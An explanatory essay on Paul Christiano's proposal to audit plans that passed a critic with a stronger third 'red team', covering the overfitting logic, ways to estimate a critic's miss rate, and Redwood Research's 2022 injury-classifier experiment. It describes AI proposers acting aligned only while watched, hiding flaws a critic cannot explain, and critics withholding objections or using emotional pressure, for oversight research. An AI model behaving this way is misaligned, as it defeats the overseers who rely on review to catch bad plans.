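# Using a stronger red team to attack plans that passed critic review

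## A proposer, a critic and a better-equipped third team

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that do what people intend), uses the phrase "adversarial collaboration" for a way of getting useful work out of people or AI systems that are more capable than whoever has to judge the work. One team proposes plans and a second team criticises them. Christiano also suggested a third team, better equipped than the other two, that attacks the plans the second team let through. Psychologists use the same phrase for an experiment that two researchers who disagree design together to settle their dispute.

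The proposal appears in Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, a copy of a post from Christiano's blog on controlling AI systems. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* says the blog was originally on Medium. The copy is undated, but the bibliography of the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) dates other posts from the blog between 2014 and 2016, so this one is probably about a decade old. Christiano presents the proposal as a story about an employer and his staff, and says that the staff stand for AI systems.

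Christiano calls the teams A, B and C. Team A is the proposer, a person or AI system that puts forward a plan. Team B is the critic, which looks for flaws in each plan, and its verdict determines whether the plan passes. Team C is the better-equipped third team. The judge, who is the employer in Christiano's story, decides whether a claimed flaw is real and serious. A passed plan is one in which the critic found no serious flaw, though it may still have one.

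The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from military exercises. A red team is a group that an organisation assigns to attack its own plans or systems as an opponent would, and a blue team defends them. Christiano's third team is a red team in this sense (he titled a 2016 post "Red teams"). In many evaluations of AI systems, the red team instead plays the misbehaving proposer, and the blue team runs the defence or the investigation.

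### The employer's problem

An employer who has hired people much smarter than himself can still get a good layout for the components on a chip. He asks for layouts, tests them and pays for the ones that do best, without having to understand why they work.

Now the employer asks the same people to design an AI system that is smarter than any of them and will act on its own in the world. He can build what they propose and watch how it behaves in a range of environments. But suppose the system shares the designers' values and not his. It would then want the designers to collect their reward, so it would act as if it shared his values for as long as he was watching. Because he could not tell from good test results whether the system really shared his values, Christiano says the employer cannot evaluate the work even after the fact.

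So he tries to understand each proposal before he pays for it, reasoning that a person can often recognise a good idea that he could not have come up with. This helps somewhat, but it also encourages his employees to look for ideas that will convince him, and most convincing ideas may not be good. He is also more likely to overlook a problem in a more complicated idea. He could raise his standards until no bad ideas get through, but Christiano suspects that being this vigilant might be harder than coming up with the idea himself.

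Rejecting every proposal the evaluator doesn't understand also has a drawback. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI system that proposes building a particle accelerator in a certain way and gives an inscrutable argument about physics to support it. The person in charge can approve the plan and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI system could have done for him. Christiano continued to work on this problem at OpenAI. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports on research from the second half of 2019 into how an evaluator can get correct and helpful answers from experts in a field they don't know.

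### Paying for criticism, and the dilemma it creates

The employer next hires a critic. He pays the proposer for ideas he thinks are good, and he pays the critic for convincing him that they are not. He then only has to recognise a flaw when the critic points it out, which is usually easier than finding it himself. Christiano thinks a critic is worth having even when there is a clear measure of performance, since the critic can point out side effects and attempts to game the measure.

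What exactly does the proposer get paid for, though? The Arbital post describes two extremes.

Under one rule, the employer rewards the proposer for a plan that sounds good to him, whether or not the critic later rejects it. The proposer then has no reason to fix flaws that are hard to spot. It produces plausible plans with ordinary defects, the critic rejects most of them, and the employer may wait many rounds for a plan he can use. The advantage is that a plan that passes was not designed to get past the critic. Christiano prefers this rule, "if it works".

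Under the other rule, the proposer earns its reward only when the plan survives the critic. Fewer plans fail, because the proposer now repairs whatever it expects the critic to find. But it can also survive by replacing a flaw with one that the critic will not find or cannot explain to the employer. In a plan for changing a bank's payment software, for example, a critic can point out a missing security check in one sentence. A failure that needs five components to interact under rare timing might take an afternoon to explain to somebody who does not write software, and the employer may not follow the explanation. If the employer refuses plans with the first kind of flaw and rewards plans with the second over thousands of rounds, the rewards will select for the second kind and the proposer will produce more of them, whether or not it intends to deceive.

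Christiano says that this should leave the employer "(slightly)" less comfortable with a plan that passes. "Slightly" seems too mild for an AI system under heavy training, where the number of rounds can be enormous and each round adds to the pressure towards inexplicable flaws.

A middle course is to apply the first rule several times. The employer watches the critic find flaws in one plausible plan after another and learns which flaws this proposer tends to leave in. The proposer still has to make plans that sound good to the employer, but now those plans must avoid the flaws he has learned to see. Christiano notes that the same concerns about overfitting eventually come back.

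### Two jobs for a third team

He tries to combine the advantages of both rules by adding a third team that is better equipped than either the proposer or the critic. He gives this team one of two jobs.

In the first, the proposer tries to produce plans that will survive the critic, as under the second payment rule. The third team then looks for further flaws in the plans that survive. The proposer does not care whether the third team overturns its plans.

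In the second, the proposer only tries to sound plausible, as under the first payment rule. Before the plan arrives, the third team coaches the employer so that he is less likely to fall for a bad plan. The third team is penalized if he accepts a plan that the critic later overturns.

The final verdict comes from the third team if it attacks and from the critic if it coaches, and in both cases the proposer has no reason to anticipate that verdict. Coaching has a problem that Christiano does not discuss, because it leaves the weaker team judging the stronger one. The coach is not penalized for flaws the critic cannot find, so it has no incentive to prepare the proposer for them. An attacking third team can use all of its extra strength, since its task is to find the flaws that the critic could not. That makes attack the more interesting job for anyone who wants to know what the critic is missing.

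### Why the proposer must not earn anything by surviving the third team

The attacking arrangement depends on the proposer being indifferent to the third team. The Arbital post explains this with little more than the word "overfitting", which points to a familiar practice in machine learning.

A system nearly always does better on the examples it was trained on than on new ones, because it has learned quirks of those examples along with the general pattern. This is called overfitting. To estimate how the system will do on new material, developers hold back some examples from training, called the test set, and score the system on them afterwards. The score is an unbiased estimate only as long as nobody uses it to improve the system.

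Even a small leak from a test can make its scores worthless. Suppose a thousand programs each answer a hundred yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The average program gets 50 right, and the best will typically get about 66. A developer who picks that program for its score will think it is good at the task, but on a hundred fresh questions it will get about 50. None of the programs had access to the answers, but because the developer used the scores to choose among them, the winner's score no longer shows how well it will do on new questions.

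In Christiano's arrangement the critic stands where the training examples stand. The proposer has worked against it for a long time, so the proposer's record of passing the critic is partly a record of good plans and partly a record of having learned the critic's habits. The third team stands where the test set stands. Nothing has pushed the proposer towards flaws that the third team in particular cannot find, and so its findings say something about how much of the record is habit-learning. (They do not say everything. If the critic and the third team think alike, a flaw that slips past one will tend to slip past the other, and the proposer can end up beating the third team by accident.)

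Suppose the third team finds serious flaws in 30 of 100 passed plans (the numbers here are invented), and the developers use those findings to train the proposer. The third team then finds serious flaws in 5 of the next 100 passed plans. The proposer may have stopped making the mistakes, or it may be making as many as before, but of a kind the third team overlooks. Either would explain the drop. Before this training, the developers could use the third team's count, for instance to estimate the critic's miss rate (the share of all flawed plans that it lets through). After the training, the proposer may well be better, but the developers can no longer tell whether it is.

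The findings can get back to the proposer by routes less obvious than training on them directly:

- If the proposer's reward arrives only when a plan goes into effect, and the third team can stop plans, then the proposer is working for the third team's approval whatever anybody intended. The employer has to settle the reward when the critic passes the plan, and let it stand if the third team later sinks the plan.
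- Developers may train several versions of a proposer and keep the version in which the third team finds least. This is the coin-tossing example again.
- The developers may use the findings to train the critic. That is a sensible thing to do with them, but a proposer that then trains against the improved critic is learning about the third team at second hand.

The developers can still act on the third team's findings. If the team finds a dangerous flaw, the employer should drop the plan, and he will probably want the critic to catch that kind of flaw next time. Once a finding has been used for teaching, though, it no longer works as a measurement, and the developers need new attacks on new plans. The third team has an advantage over a fixed set of test questions because it can search afresh each time. But it brings the same habits to each search, and a proposer that has learned those habits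 will do too well even on new attacks, so the developers would eventually want different attackers too.

A harder problem is that the employer controls the proposer's reward but not necessarily what the proposer wants, so the proposer may not be indifferent to what the third team finds. Christiano raises the possibility of ulterior motives and answers that the incentives should be large enough for both teams to care much more about winning than about whether the employer accepts their ideas. That is a reasonable aim for human employees. But the employer was worried in the first place about a proposer with values of its own, which might want a particular flawed plan to go into effect and care a great deal about whether the third team stops it. Keeping the third team's findings out of training would still deprive that proposer of practice against the third team, but it wouldn't make the proposer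 indifferent. So the argument for keeping the findings out of training is strong against flaws that training produced by selection, and weaker against a proposer that is deliberately hiding something and can reason about who will inspect its plan next.

### Why not use the third team as the critic?

If the third team is better, why bother with the critic at all?

The third team can't replace the critic, partly because it can't judge enough plans. Training can require verdicts on a very large number of plans, and a team that spends a week on each cannot supply them. If the team consists of the few best experts in a field, more money won't add to their number. If a faster critic stops 900 of 1,000 plans, the third team can spend a week on each of the remaining 100, or on each of a sample of them. Christiano makes the related point that how much stronger a critic should be depends on how the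 harm from taking extra time compares with the harm from accepting a bad idea.

Even if the third team were free, the employer would have a reason not to use it as the critic. If it replaced the critic, the proposer's reward would depend on getting plans past it, and the proposer would adapt. The employer would then have a stronger critic but no independent check, and would need a fourth team to provide one. The proposer learns to get past whichever team supplies its reward, so the employer has to keep one team out of that role. It makes sense to keep out the team whose verdict he would least like to see corrupted.

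This assumes that the proposer could learn to get past the third team. If the third team were so capable that no flaw in the proposer's plans could escape it, adaptation would not matter, and the employer should use that team as the critic from the start. Christiano's ideal critic is smarter than the proposer, and he hopes that a good enough idea will look good however smart the critic is. Using the third team after the critic is meant for cases where the critic falls short of that ideal and the employer wants to know by how much.

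Eric Drexler's open agency model has proposers and critics but no better-equipped third team. In the model, people give large tasks to separate AI roles instead of one unified agent. Generative models produce a variety of plans, a variety of critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan within a set schedule and budget. Drexler lists auditing among the functions to keep separate from planning. But no team with greater means than the critics has the job of attacking the plans they let through, and no verdicts are hidden from the planners. Evaluation is meant to guide the revision of plans, which is sensible for getting work done but leaves open how anyone would find out what the critics miss.

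### What "better-equipped" can mean

Christiano describes the third team only as better-equipped. He says the critic would ideally be smarter than the proposer, know more, have longer to deliberate and be able to listen in on the proposer's thinking. The same advantages make sense for a third team, as do more computing power and better tools when the teams are AI systems or people working with them.

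- More skill lets a team see a flaw that the critic would look straight at without noticing.
- More time lets it follow up suspicions that the critic had to drop.
- More computing power does something similar for an AI attacker, which can reason for longer, run more attempts in parallel, or both.
- Better tools turn an opinion about the plan into a test of it. An attacker who can run the code does not have to argue about what the code would do.
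- More information, such as the data behind a plan or the record of earlier failures, exposes errors that no amount of cleverness would reveal from the plan alone.
- Access to the proposer's reasoning shows which options it considered and why it dropped them.

These advantages are poor substitutes for one another. Another month helps if a known method would eventually find the flaw, but does little if finding it requires an idea that nobody on the team has had. Access to the proposer's reasoning differs from the others because it bears directly on deceit. Christiano argues that the proposer would find it very difficult to mislead anyone deliberately if the critic knew everything the proposer knew and could overhear as much of its thinking as possible. He speculates that two machine intelligences might literally share the same mental state. This is a much stronger condition than being able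 to read the notes an AI system writes while it works, since the notes may leave out what matters.

The third team has to beat the critic, at least on some kinds of flaw, to find things the critic missed. It may also have to match or beat a capable proposer to find things the proposer hid, which is much harder if the proposer is the most capable system around. Christiano's third team is better equipped than both, but an actual organisation may only manage a team that is better equipped than the critic. Another mechanism listed in the Arbital post, which Christiano calls throttling, would narrow the gap between the third team and the proposer by limiting how capable the proposer is. Under throttling, an employer works with employees who are smarter than the employer only by the minimum that the job requires.

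### Keeping the third team honest

A third team that is paid to find flaws has a strong incentive to report them whether or not they exist. Christiano's warnings about the critic apply even more to a stronger team. It may say that a problem is serious but too subtle to explain easily, make desperate emotional appeals, or try to frighten whoever would carry out the plan. If it is much smarter than the proposer, it may always be able to show that a plan was imperfect.

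He suggests several remedies. One is to allow rounds of rebuttal, in which the proposer defends the plan or changes it to address the objection. Another is to count only significant flaws, because almost any plan can be improved and at some point the employer should accept one in which the critic can find nothing serious. A third is to call some outcomes a tie, in which case the employer neither uses the plan nor rewards the critic.

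Rebuttal is harder to carry over to the third team. If the proposer answers the third team's objections, it learns what the third team found, and the check is no longer held out. A proposer that is indifferent to the result would also have no reason to defend the plan well. For repeated rounds, Christiano recommends independent teams, with a new team A′ after a plan fails, so that the original proposer cannot earn more by having its first plan rejected. Similarly, the employer could appoint a separate defender to answer the third team and keep the exchange from the proposer. The defender will know the plan less well than the proposer, so some objections will stand that the proposer could have answered.

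A critic can also fail in the opposite way, by holding back objections to a plan it wants adopted, and a proposer that knows this may offer such a plan. Christiano again proposes making the reward for winning outweigh any interest in the outcome. This failure would be especially hard to notice in a third team, because the team would submit the same report whether it held back objections or found none.

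A confirmed finding is a flaw that the third team claimed and that the judge has checked and accepted. This limits the third team's usefulness, because a real flaw goes unconfirmed if the team cannot make the judge understand it, and extra equipment alone does not remove that limit. The limit matters less when a flaw is easy to demonstrate. The team can show that a program crashes on a particular input without a persuasive argument, but it needs a very persuasive one to establish that a policy will erode trust over ten years. Christiano recommends asking proposers for plans that can be shown to be bad if they are bad.

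Ties follow from the same limit. When the third team insists there is a problem that the judge can neither confirm nor dismiss, a tie keeps the plan out of use without rewarding the team. Anyone tallying the third team's results then has to decide how to count that plan, since it has neither a confirmed problem nor a clean result.

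## Estimating the critic's miss rate from the third team's findings

The third team reports only the flaws it found in the passed plans it attacked. To estimate how often the critic passes a flawed plan, the employer has to correct for both the plans the team didn't attack and the flaws it missed. The first correction is easy if the team chose its targets at random, but the second is much harder.

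Besides the miss rate, which is the share of all flawed plans that the critic passed, the calculation uses two other rates:

- The false omission rate is the share of all passed plans that are flawed. It describes the pile of passed plans.
- The detection rate is the share of flawed plans, among those the third team attacks, in which the team finds the flaw. It describes the third team.

### From six findings to a miss rate

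This section uses one example with invented numbers throughout. Suppose a proposer submits 1,000 plans and the critic stops 200. The judge checks the critic's objections and agrees that 160 of these plans are flawed, so the other 40 were false alarms. The critic passes the remaining 800. The third team attacks 200 of those, chosen at random, and the judge confirms a flaw in 6.

If the team found every flaw, then 6 of the 200 plans it attacked, or 3%, are flawed. Because the team chose those plans at random, about 3% of all 800 passed plans, or 24 plans, should be flawed too. The critic stopped 160 flawed plans and passed about 24, so it missed 24 of 184, or 13%.

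But the team may not find every flaw. If it finds 60% of them, its 6 findings came from about 10 flawed plans, and the 800 passed plans contain about 40. In general:

flawed passed plans = passed plans × confirmed findings ÷ (plans attacked × detection rate)

miss rate = flawed passed plans ÷ (flawed passed plans + flawed stopped plans)

| Detection rate | Flawed plans among the 200 attacked | Flawed plans among all 800 passed | False omission rate | Miss rate |
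|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 24 | 3% | 13% |
| 60% | 10 | 40 | 5% | 20% |
| 30% | 20 | 80 | 10% | 33% |

Given the third team's six findings, the critic could be missing either one flawed plan in eight or one in three. The raw miss rate of 13% is a lower bound, because counting any flaws the third team overlooked would raise it.

The estimated miss rate of 13% is a floor only if the sample is representative and the judge accepts no false claims. With 6 findings in 200 attacks, a 95% confidence interval for the share of passed plans with a findable flaw runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%. That is 9 to 51 of the 800 passed plans, or a miss rate between 5% and 24%, even if the team overlooks nothing. If the judge wrongly accepted two of the six claims, the estimate should have been 9% instead of 13%. Such mistakes are a real worry with AI attackers that make many false claims.

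The employer can allow for ties by calculating the miss rate twice. If 3 more plans end in a tie, counting them as sound gives 13%, and counting them as flawed gives 18%. If the gap is wide, his problem is less with the critic than with flaws that nobody can explain to the judge.

People often quote the false omission rate when they mean the miss rate, usually because it is smaller. Another critic might also pass 800 plans, 24 of them flawed, but stop only 24 flawed plans. Its false omission rate would be the same 3%, but it would miss half of the flawed plans (24 of 48). The false omission rate matters to someone about to carry out a passed plan. It also depends on the quality of the proposals, so it can fall because the proposer improved, even if the critic did not. The employer needs the miss rate to judge the critic, and he can compute it only if somebody counted the flawed plans the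 critic stopped.

### When the third team finds nothing

If the team attacks its 200 plans and the judge confirms no flaws, the formula gives a miss rate of zero, which is too optimistic. A more useful figure is the highest rate of findable flaws that would still leave a reasonable chance of this result.

If each attack has a chance p of ending in a confirmed finding, the chance of 200 attacks in a row without one is (1 − p)^200. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p = 1.49%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one finding more than 95% of the time. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after n attempts with no findings, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Here that is 3/200, or 1.5%. (The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.)

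The 1.5% is an upper limit on the share of passed plans with flaws that the team would have found. To get a limit on the false omission rate, the employer must divide it by the team's detection rate. If the team finds every flaw, at most 12 of the 800 passed plans are flawed and the critic's miss rate is at most 7%. If the team finds 30% of flaws, the limit rises to 5% of passed plans, or 40 plans, and the critic could be missing 20% of all flawed plans. If the team finds only one flaw in twenty, it could return the same clean report even if the critic missed 60% of all flawed plans.

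To show that no more than one passed plan in a thousand is flawed, a team that detects every flaw would need about 3,000 attacks without a finding, and a team that detects 30% of flaws would need about 10,000. At a week per plan, 3,000 attacks would take one team nearly sixty years.

### Why the detection rate stays unknown

The third team found flaws in 6 of the passed plans it attacked. The employer wants to know how many of the attacked plans were flawed and what share of those the team caught, but 6 is only the product of these two numbers. There could have been 6 flawed plans, of which the team caught all, or 10, of which it caught 60%, or 20, of which it caught 30%. More attacks of the same sort would give a more precise estimate of the product but leave the two factors as uncertain as before.

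Medical researchers have a related problem when they evaluate a cheap test by comparing it with a more reliable reference test. The reference test may be expensive or invasive, so doctors mostly give it to patients who tested positive on the cheap one. Few false negatives are found as a result, and the cheap test seems to miss fewer cases than it does. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described this problem, called verification bias, and a correction for it in 1983.

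The employer would make the same mistake if he counted only the checked plans. The judge confirmed 160 flaws in stopped plans and 6 in passed ones, so the critic seems to have caught 160 of 166 and missed under 4%. But the judge checked every stopped plan, while the third team attacked only a quarter of the passed ones. Begg and Greenes's correction takes the share of diseased patients among the checked negatives and applies it to all the negatives. For the employer, this means multiplying 6 by 4, which gives an estimated 24 missed plans and a miss rate of 13%.

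The correction assumes that the reference test is right. The third team is better than the critic, but it still overlooks some flaws, and these remain in the plans it called clean. The employer therefore needs evidence of how well the team finds flaws, which he can get by testing it on plans he already knows to be flawed or by comparing it with another team.

### Testing the third team on plans the critic stopped

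The employer already has 160 plans with confirmed flaws. He can take 50 of these at random, remove the critic's verdict and comments, and mix them with the 200 passed plans before giving them all to the third team. If the team finds the flaw in 30 of the 50, its detection rate on them is 60%, and the estimated miss rate is 20%.

The team must not know which plans the critic passed and which it stopped. If the team knows a plan was stopped, it knows there is something to find and will keep looking where it would otherwise have moved on. It must not know the critic's objections either, because it could then repeat them.

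Because the test used only 50 plans, a score of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 45% to 74%. This uncertainty alone gives a miss rate between 17% and 25%, and the range widens further when the employer accounts for chance in the number of findings, which was 6.

A worse difficulty is that the critic stopped only the plans whose flaws it could see. Software engineers ran into a similar problem in the 1970s. Harlan Mills suggested planting artificial defects in a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real defects they had overlooked. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports that later authors objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The flaws in stopped plans are natural, but they are still the more visible ones, so the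 third team will probably find a larger share of them than of the flaws the critic missed. If it finds 60% of the flaws the critic caught but only 30% of those the critic missed, the employer will calculate a miss rate of 20% when the true rate is 33%.

Adding plans that the critic passed and that later went wrong in use could improve the test, provided the third team doesn't know what happened to them. These plans contain the kind of flaw the test needs, one the critic missed. However, they are rare if the critic is good, and they don't cover flaws that never become apparent in use.

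### Comparing two teams

To estimate how many fish are in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch more. If many of the fish in the later catch have marks, the first catch must have included a large part of the population. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects a group of inspectors missed in a document. A defect that a second inspector also finds counts as recaptured.

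The employer can do this with two third teams, here called North and South, that work without talking to each other. Six findings are too few, so he has both teams attack the same 400 passed plans. The judge confirms flaws that North found in 12 plans, the same 3% as before, and flaws that South found in 15. Six plans are in both groups.

| | South found the flaw | South did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
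| North found the flaw | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| North did not | 9 | 9 (estimated) | 18 (estimated) |
| Total | 15 | 15 (estimated) | 30 (estimated) |

North found 6 of the 15 flaws that South found, or 40%. If North also found 40% of all the flaws in the pile, then its 12 findings put the total at 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which multiplies the two teams' counts and divides by the number of flaws both found: 12 × 15 ÷ 6 = 30.

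*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the same formula by estimating the empty cell of such a table, the number of flawed plans both teams missed. If the teams' successes are independent, this is the number only North found times the number only South found, divided by the number both found, or 6 × 9 ÷ 6 = 9. Adding the 21 distinct flawed plans the teams found between them again gives an estimated total of 30.

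Thirty flawed plans in 400 suggest 60 in all 800, which would make the critic's miss rate 60 in 220, or 27%. Taking North's findings alone at face value would have given 13%.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of findings the teams share, which is small. If they had shared 4 findings instead of 6, the estimate would have been 45 flawed plans; with 8 shared, it would have been about 22. With none shared, the formula divides by zero. Douglas Chapman's version adds one to each count before multiplying and dividing, then subtracts one from the result. This avoids dividing by zero and corrects a bias in small samples. It gives just under 29 for the example.

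The employer also has to decide what counts as the same flaw. If North and South object to different things in the same plan, that isn't a recapture, even though the plan is on both lists. If they describe one flaw in two ways and the employer misses the match, the overlap looks too small and the estimate is too large. In the experiments behind *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001), two people went through the inspectors' lists and merged the duplicates. The ordinary formula doesn't work if the teams will disclose only how many defects they found, not which ones. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) constructs estimators for that situation.

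Testing the third team on stopped plans is also a form of capture-recapture, with the critic as the first team. The critic found 160 flawed plans. A third team with a 60% detection rate would find 96 of those, and its 6 findings imply that it would find 24 more among all the passed plans, for a total of 120. The formula gives 160 × 120 ÷ 96 = 200 flawed plans. The critic passed 40 of these, which is the same 20% miss rate as before. The two methods therefore have the same main weakness: both assume that flaws missed by one reviewer are no harder for the next reviewer to find than other flaws.

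### Flaws that are hard for everyone

Suppose that another 30 of the 400 plans have flaws that neither North nor South could find. The teams would still report 12 and 15 findings, with 6 shared, and the employer would still calculate 30 flawed plans when there were 60. He has estimated only the number of flawed plans that teams like these can find.

The error does not require invisible flaws. It is enough that some flaws are harder than others for both teams. Say there are N flaws, and each team finds a given flaw with some probability p that varies from flaw to flaw. Each team's expected number of findings is N times the average of p. The expected number of shared findings is N times the average of p². Putting these into the formula gives

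estimate ≈ N × (average of p)² ÷ (average of p²)

The average of the squares is at least as large as the square of the average, with equality only if every p is the same. So when difficulty varies, the estimate tends to be lower than N. Easy flaws make up too much of the overlap, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are.

The shortfall can be large. In one case, El Emam and Laitenberger simulated a document with 30 defects, 10 easy to detect (a probability of 0.9, before allowing for the inspector's own ability) and 20 hard (0.1). The formula above gives an estimate of about 15 defects for this document, half the true number.

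Evidence from real inspections supports the same conclusion. In 1994 and 1995, software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center read requirements documents whose defects the experimenters already knew. Briand and colleagues used the results for eight documents, each with 15 to 29 defects and six to eight inspectors. They formed every possible group of two or more inspectors, ran several capture-recapture models on each group's findings, and compared the estimated defect totals with the true ones.

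The typical estimate was too low for most models and group sizes. No model was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors, and with three, even the best had a median error of more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, models that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors between 5% and 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions, which makes the estimates too low. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed the field in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* and found that most evaluations recommended a model that lets defects differ in difficulty.

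Four inspectors are hard to find when strong teams are scarce. The employer could run four copies of one AI system, but they would share its blind spots, so they would not be independent in the way the method requires.

El Emam and Laitenberger are more hopeful about estimates from two inspectors. They argue that an organisation mostly uses the estimate to decide whether to inspect again, and that a biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, and the organisation requires them to find at least 57%. If a model puts the total 20% too low, at 24, they appear to have found 83% instead of 67%, but the document passes either way. In their simulations, Chapman's estimator led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

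But underestimating the total number of defects always makes a document more likely to pass. If the inspectors had found 15 of the 30 defects, they would have missed the standard, but the same 20% error would have made their 50% look like 62.5%, and the document would have passed. For an employer deciding whether he can rely on his critic, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

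AI reviewers have also missed the same bugs as each other. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI code reviewers on 1,088 exploitable bugs. The reviewer using OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol caught 91% of all the bugs, but only 69% of those missed by the reviewer using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In total, 28 bugs got past all three reviewers, compared with about two if their misses had been independent.

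The estimate can also come out too high. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors who collaborate will have more findings in common, while inspectors who specialise in different types of defect will have fewer. If North runs the code and South reads the specification, each may find what the other cannot, and the small overlap will suggest many undiscovered flaws that don't exist. A cautious employer would rather overestimate the remaining flaws than underestimate them. Two teams that work differently also find more real flaws between them, so he has good reason to prefer them to two similar teams, even though the formula suits neither pair. Collaboration has no benefit here, since a single conversation between North and South can inflate the overlap and make it seem that few flaws remain.

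### How lawyers check what a document search missed

In American civil cases, each side must hand over the documents the other side has asked for, called responsive documents. A company may have millions of emails to search, so lawyers often use software that learns from documents they have already sorted, and no human reads a large part of the collection. The opposing side will want to know how many responsive documents the search discarded.

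Lawyers use an elusion test to check what a document search missed. They read a random sample of the documents the search discarded, and the elusion rate is the share of that sample that is responsive, meaning relevant to the request. If a responsive document corresponds to a flawed plan, and finding it corresponds to the critic stopping the plan, the elusion rate is the false omission rate. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the search found, and it equals one minus the miss rate.

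The 2018 court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Northern District of Illinois) goes further and requires the party to sample the documents its search found as well as those it discarded. The party draws random samples totaling 3,000 documents. If it used software in its review, 500 come from the documents it identified as responsive, 500 from those a human reviewer rejected, and 2,000 from those the software excluded from human review. If people did all the reviewing, 500 come from the responsive documents and 2,500 from the rejected ones. The party mixes the documents together and removes any sign of where each came from or how it was classified. A lawyer who knows the case then reclassifies them all.

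To estimate recall, the party multiplies the size of each pile by the share of its sample that the expert found responsive. Suppose the search found 100,000 documents and the expert agrees with 450 of the 500 sampled, which implies 90,000 responsive documents found. Human reviewers rejected 50,000, and the expert finds 10 responsive documents in a sample of 500, which implies 1,000 missed. The software excluded a million, and the expert finds 60 in a sample of 2,000, which implies another 30,000 missed. Recall is then 90,000 out of 121,000, or 74%. The search missed about a quarter of the responsive documents despite an elusion rate of only 3% in the software's pile, because that pile is so large.

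The expert may also overlook responsive documents, and the order provides no separate measure of how often. Sampling both piles helps with this, because if the expert recognises only 60% of the responsive documents in every pile, the counts all shrink by the same proportion and recall stays the same. In the employer's example, he can likewise ignore the detection rate and compare the 24 flawed plans that the third team's findings imply among passed plans with the 96 it would find among stopped ones, which gives a miss rate of 24 out of 120, or 20%. This works only if the expert is equally good on both piles. Documents that the first reviewers rejected may well be harder to recognise as responsive, and the order allows the expert to be someone who took part in the original review and who may repeat the same misjudgement.

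The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois treats an estimated recall of about 70% to 80%, or a miss rate of 20% to 30%, as consistent with an adequate review, but not as decisive. The opposing party receives copies of the missed documents from the sample, except privileged ones, and both sides consider whether they are new and important or merely duplicates. If a substantial number of them matter, the review continues and the reviewing party may have to repeat the test. An employer should examine his six findings the same way. A critic that misses 13% of flawed plans may be acceptable if the missed flaws would waste some money, but not if one of them would have let an attacker into a bank's payment system.

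### Choosing targets by suspicion

So far the third team has attacked plans chosen at random. A strong team will usually want to pick its own, and it should if the aim is to stop bad plans, because an experienced attacker who goes straight for the plans that look wrong will find more flaws in a week than one who works through a random sample.

The findings no longer scale up, however. Suppose the team picks the 200 most suspicious of the 800 passed plans and the judge confirms flaws in 18. Multiplying by four gives 72 flawed plans and a miss rate of 31%, which is right only if the other 600 plans are flawed at the same rate. The team chose the 200 because it expected them to be worse, so the other 600 may contain hardly any flaws, or they may be worse than the 200 if the team's instincts are bad. The employer can conclude only that the critic passed at least 18 flawed plans, which puts its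 miss rate for this batch at 10% or more (18 of 178).

Medical researchers make the same distinction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, in the BMJ, explains that when the first test's result alone determines who gets the reference test, the estimated share of the first test's negative results that are correct is unbiased. The estimate is affected if doctors also consider other information about the patient. Similarly, choosing passed plans to attack at random relies only on the critic's verdict, whereas choosing the ones that look suspicious also relies on other information.

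A clean report is also harder to interpret when the team picks the plans itself, because the rule of three applies only if the attacked plans are a fair sample of all the plans. If the team attacks the 200 plans it trusts least and finds nothing, that may be strong evidence that few of the 800 are flawed, but only if there is reason to think the plans it distrusts are more likely to be flawed.

The employer can estimate the miss rate while still directing some attacks at the most suspicious plans. The third team first ranks all 800 plans by how suspicious they look, then attacks the top 100 and a random 100 of the other 700. Suppose the judge confirms flaws in 10 of the suspicious plans and 2 of the randomly chosen ones. Each of the 10 counts once, because the team attacked every plan in that group. Each of the 2 counts seven times, because the team attacked only a seventh of the other group.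 The estimated total is 10 + 14 = 24 flawed plans, the same as from the random sample, but the team has caught 12 flawed plans with the effort that previously caught 6.

Under this arrangement, the total depends heavily on those two findings, since one more or one fewer would change it by seven plans. The employer still has to allow for the detection rate, which may well be lower among the 700 plans that did not initially look suspicious.

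## A filter for violent text, attacked by paid contractors (Redwood Research, 2022)

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built something close to Christiano's three teams out of small language models and paid contractors. Christiano had suggested the project. A language model proposed continuations of stories, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) blocked the ones in which somebody gets hurt, and contractors searched for injuries that it would let through. The models are long out of date, and the classifier had only 304 million parameters. The experiment is still useful because the team measured both how often the filter failed on ordinary text and how long a person needed to find a failure, and the two measures gave very different impressions.

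### The filter and the attack

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used injuries as an arbitrary stand-in for a catastrophe that an AI system must never cause. They wanted something ordinary people could recognise but nobody could define in code. Each "snippet" was three sentences of fan fiction followed by one from the language model. A snippet counted as injurious if the last sentence introduced a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death also counted.

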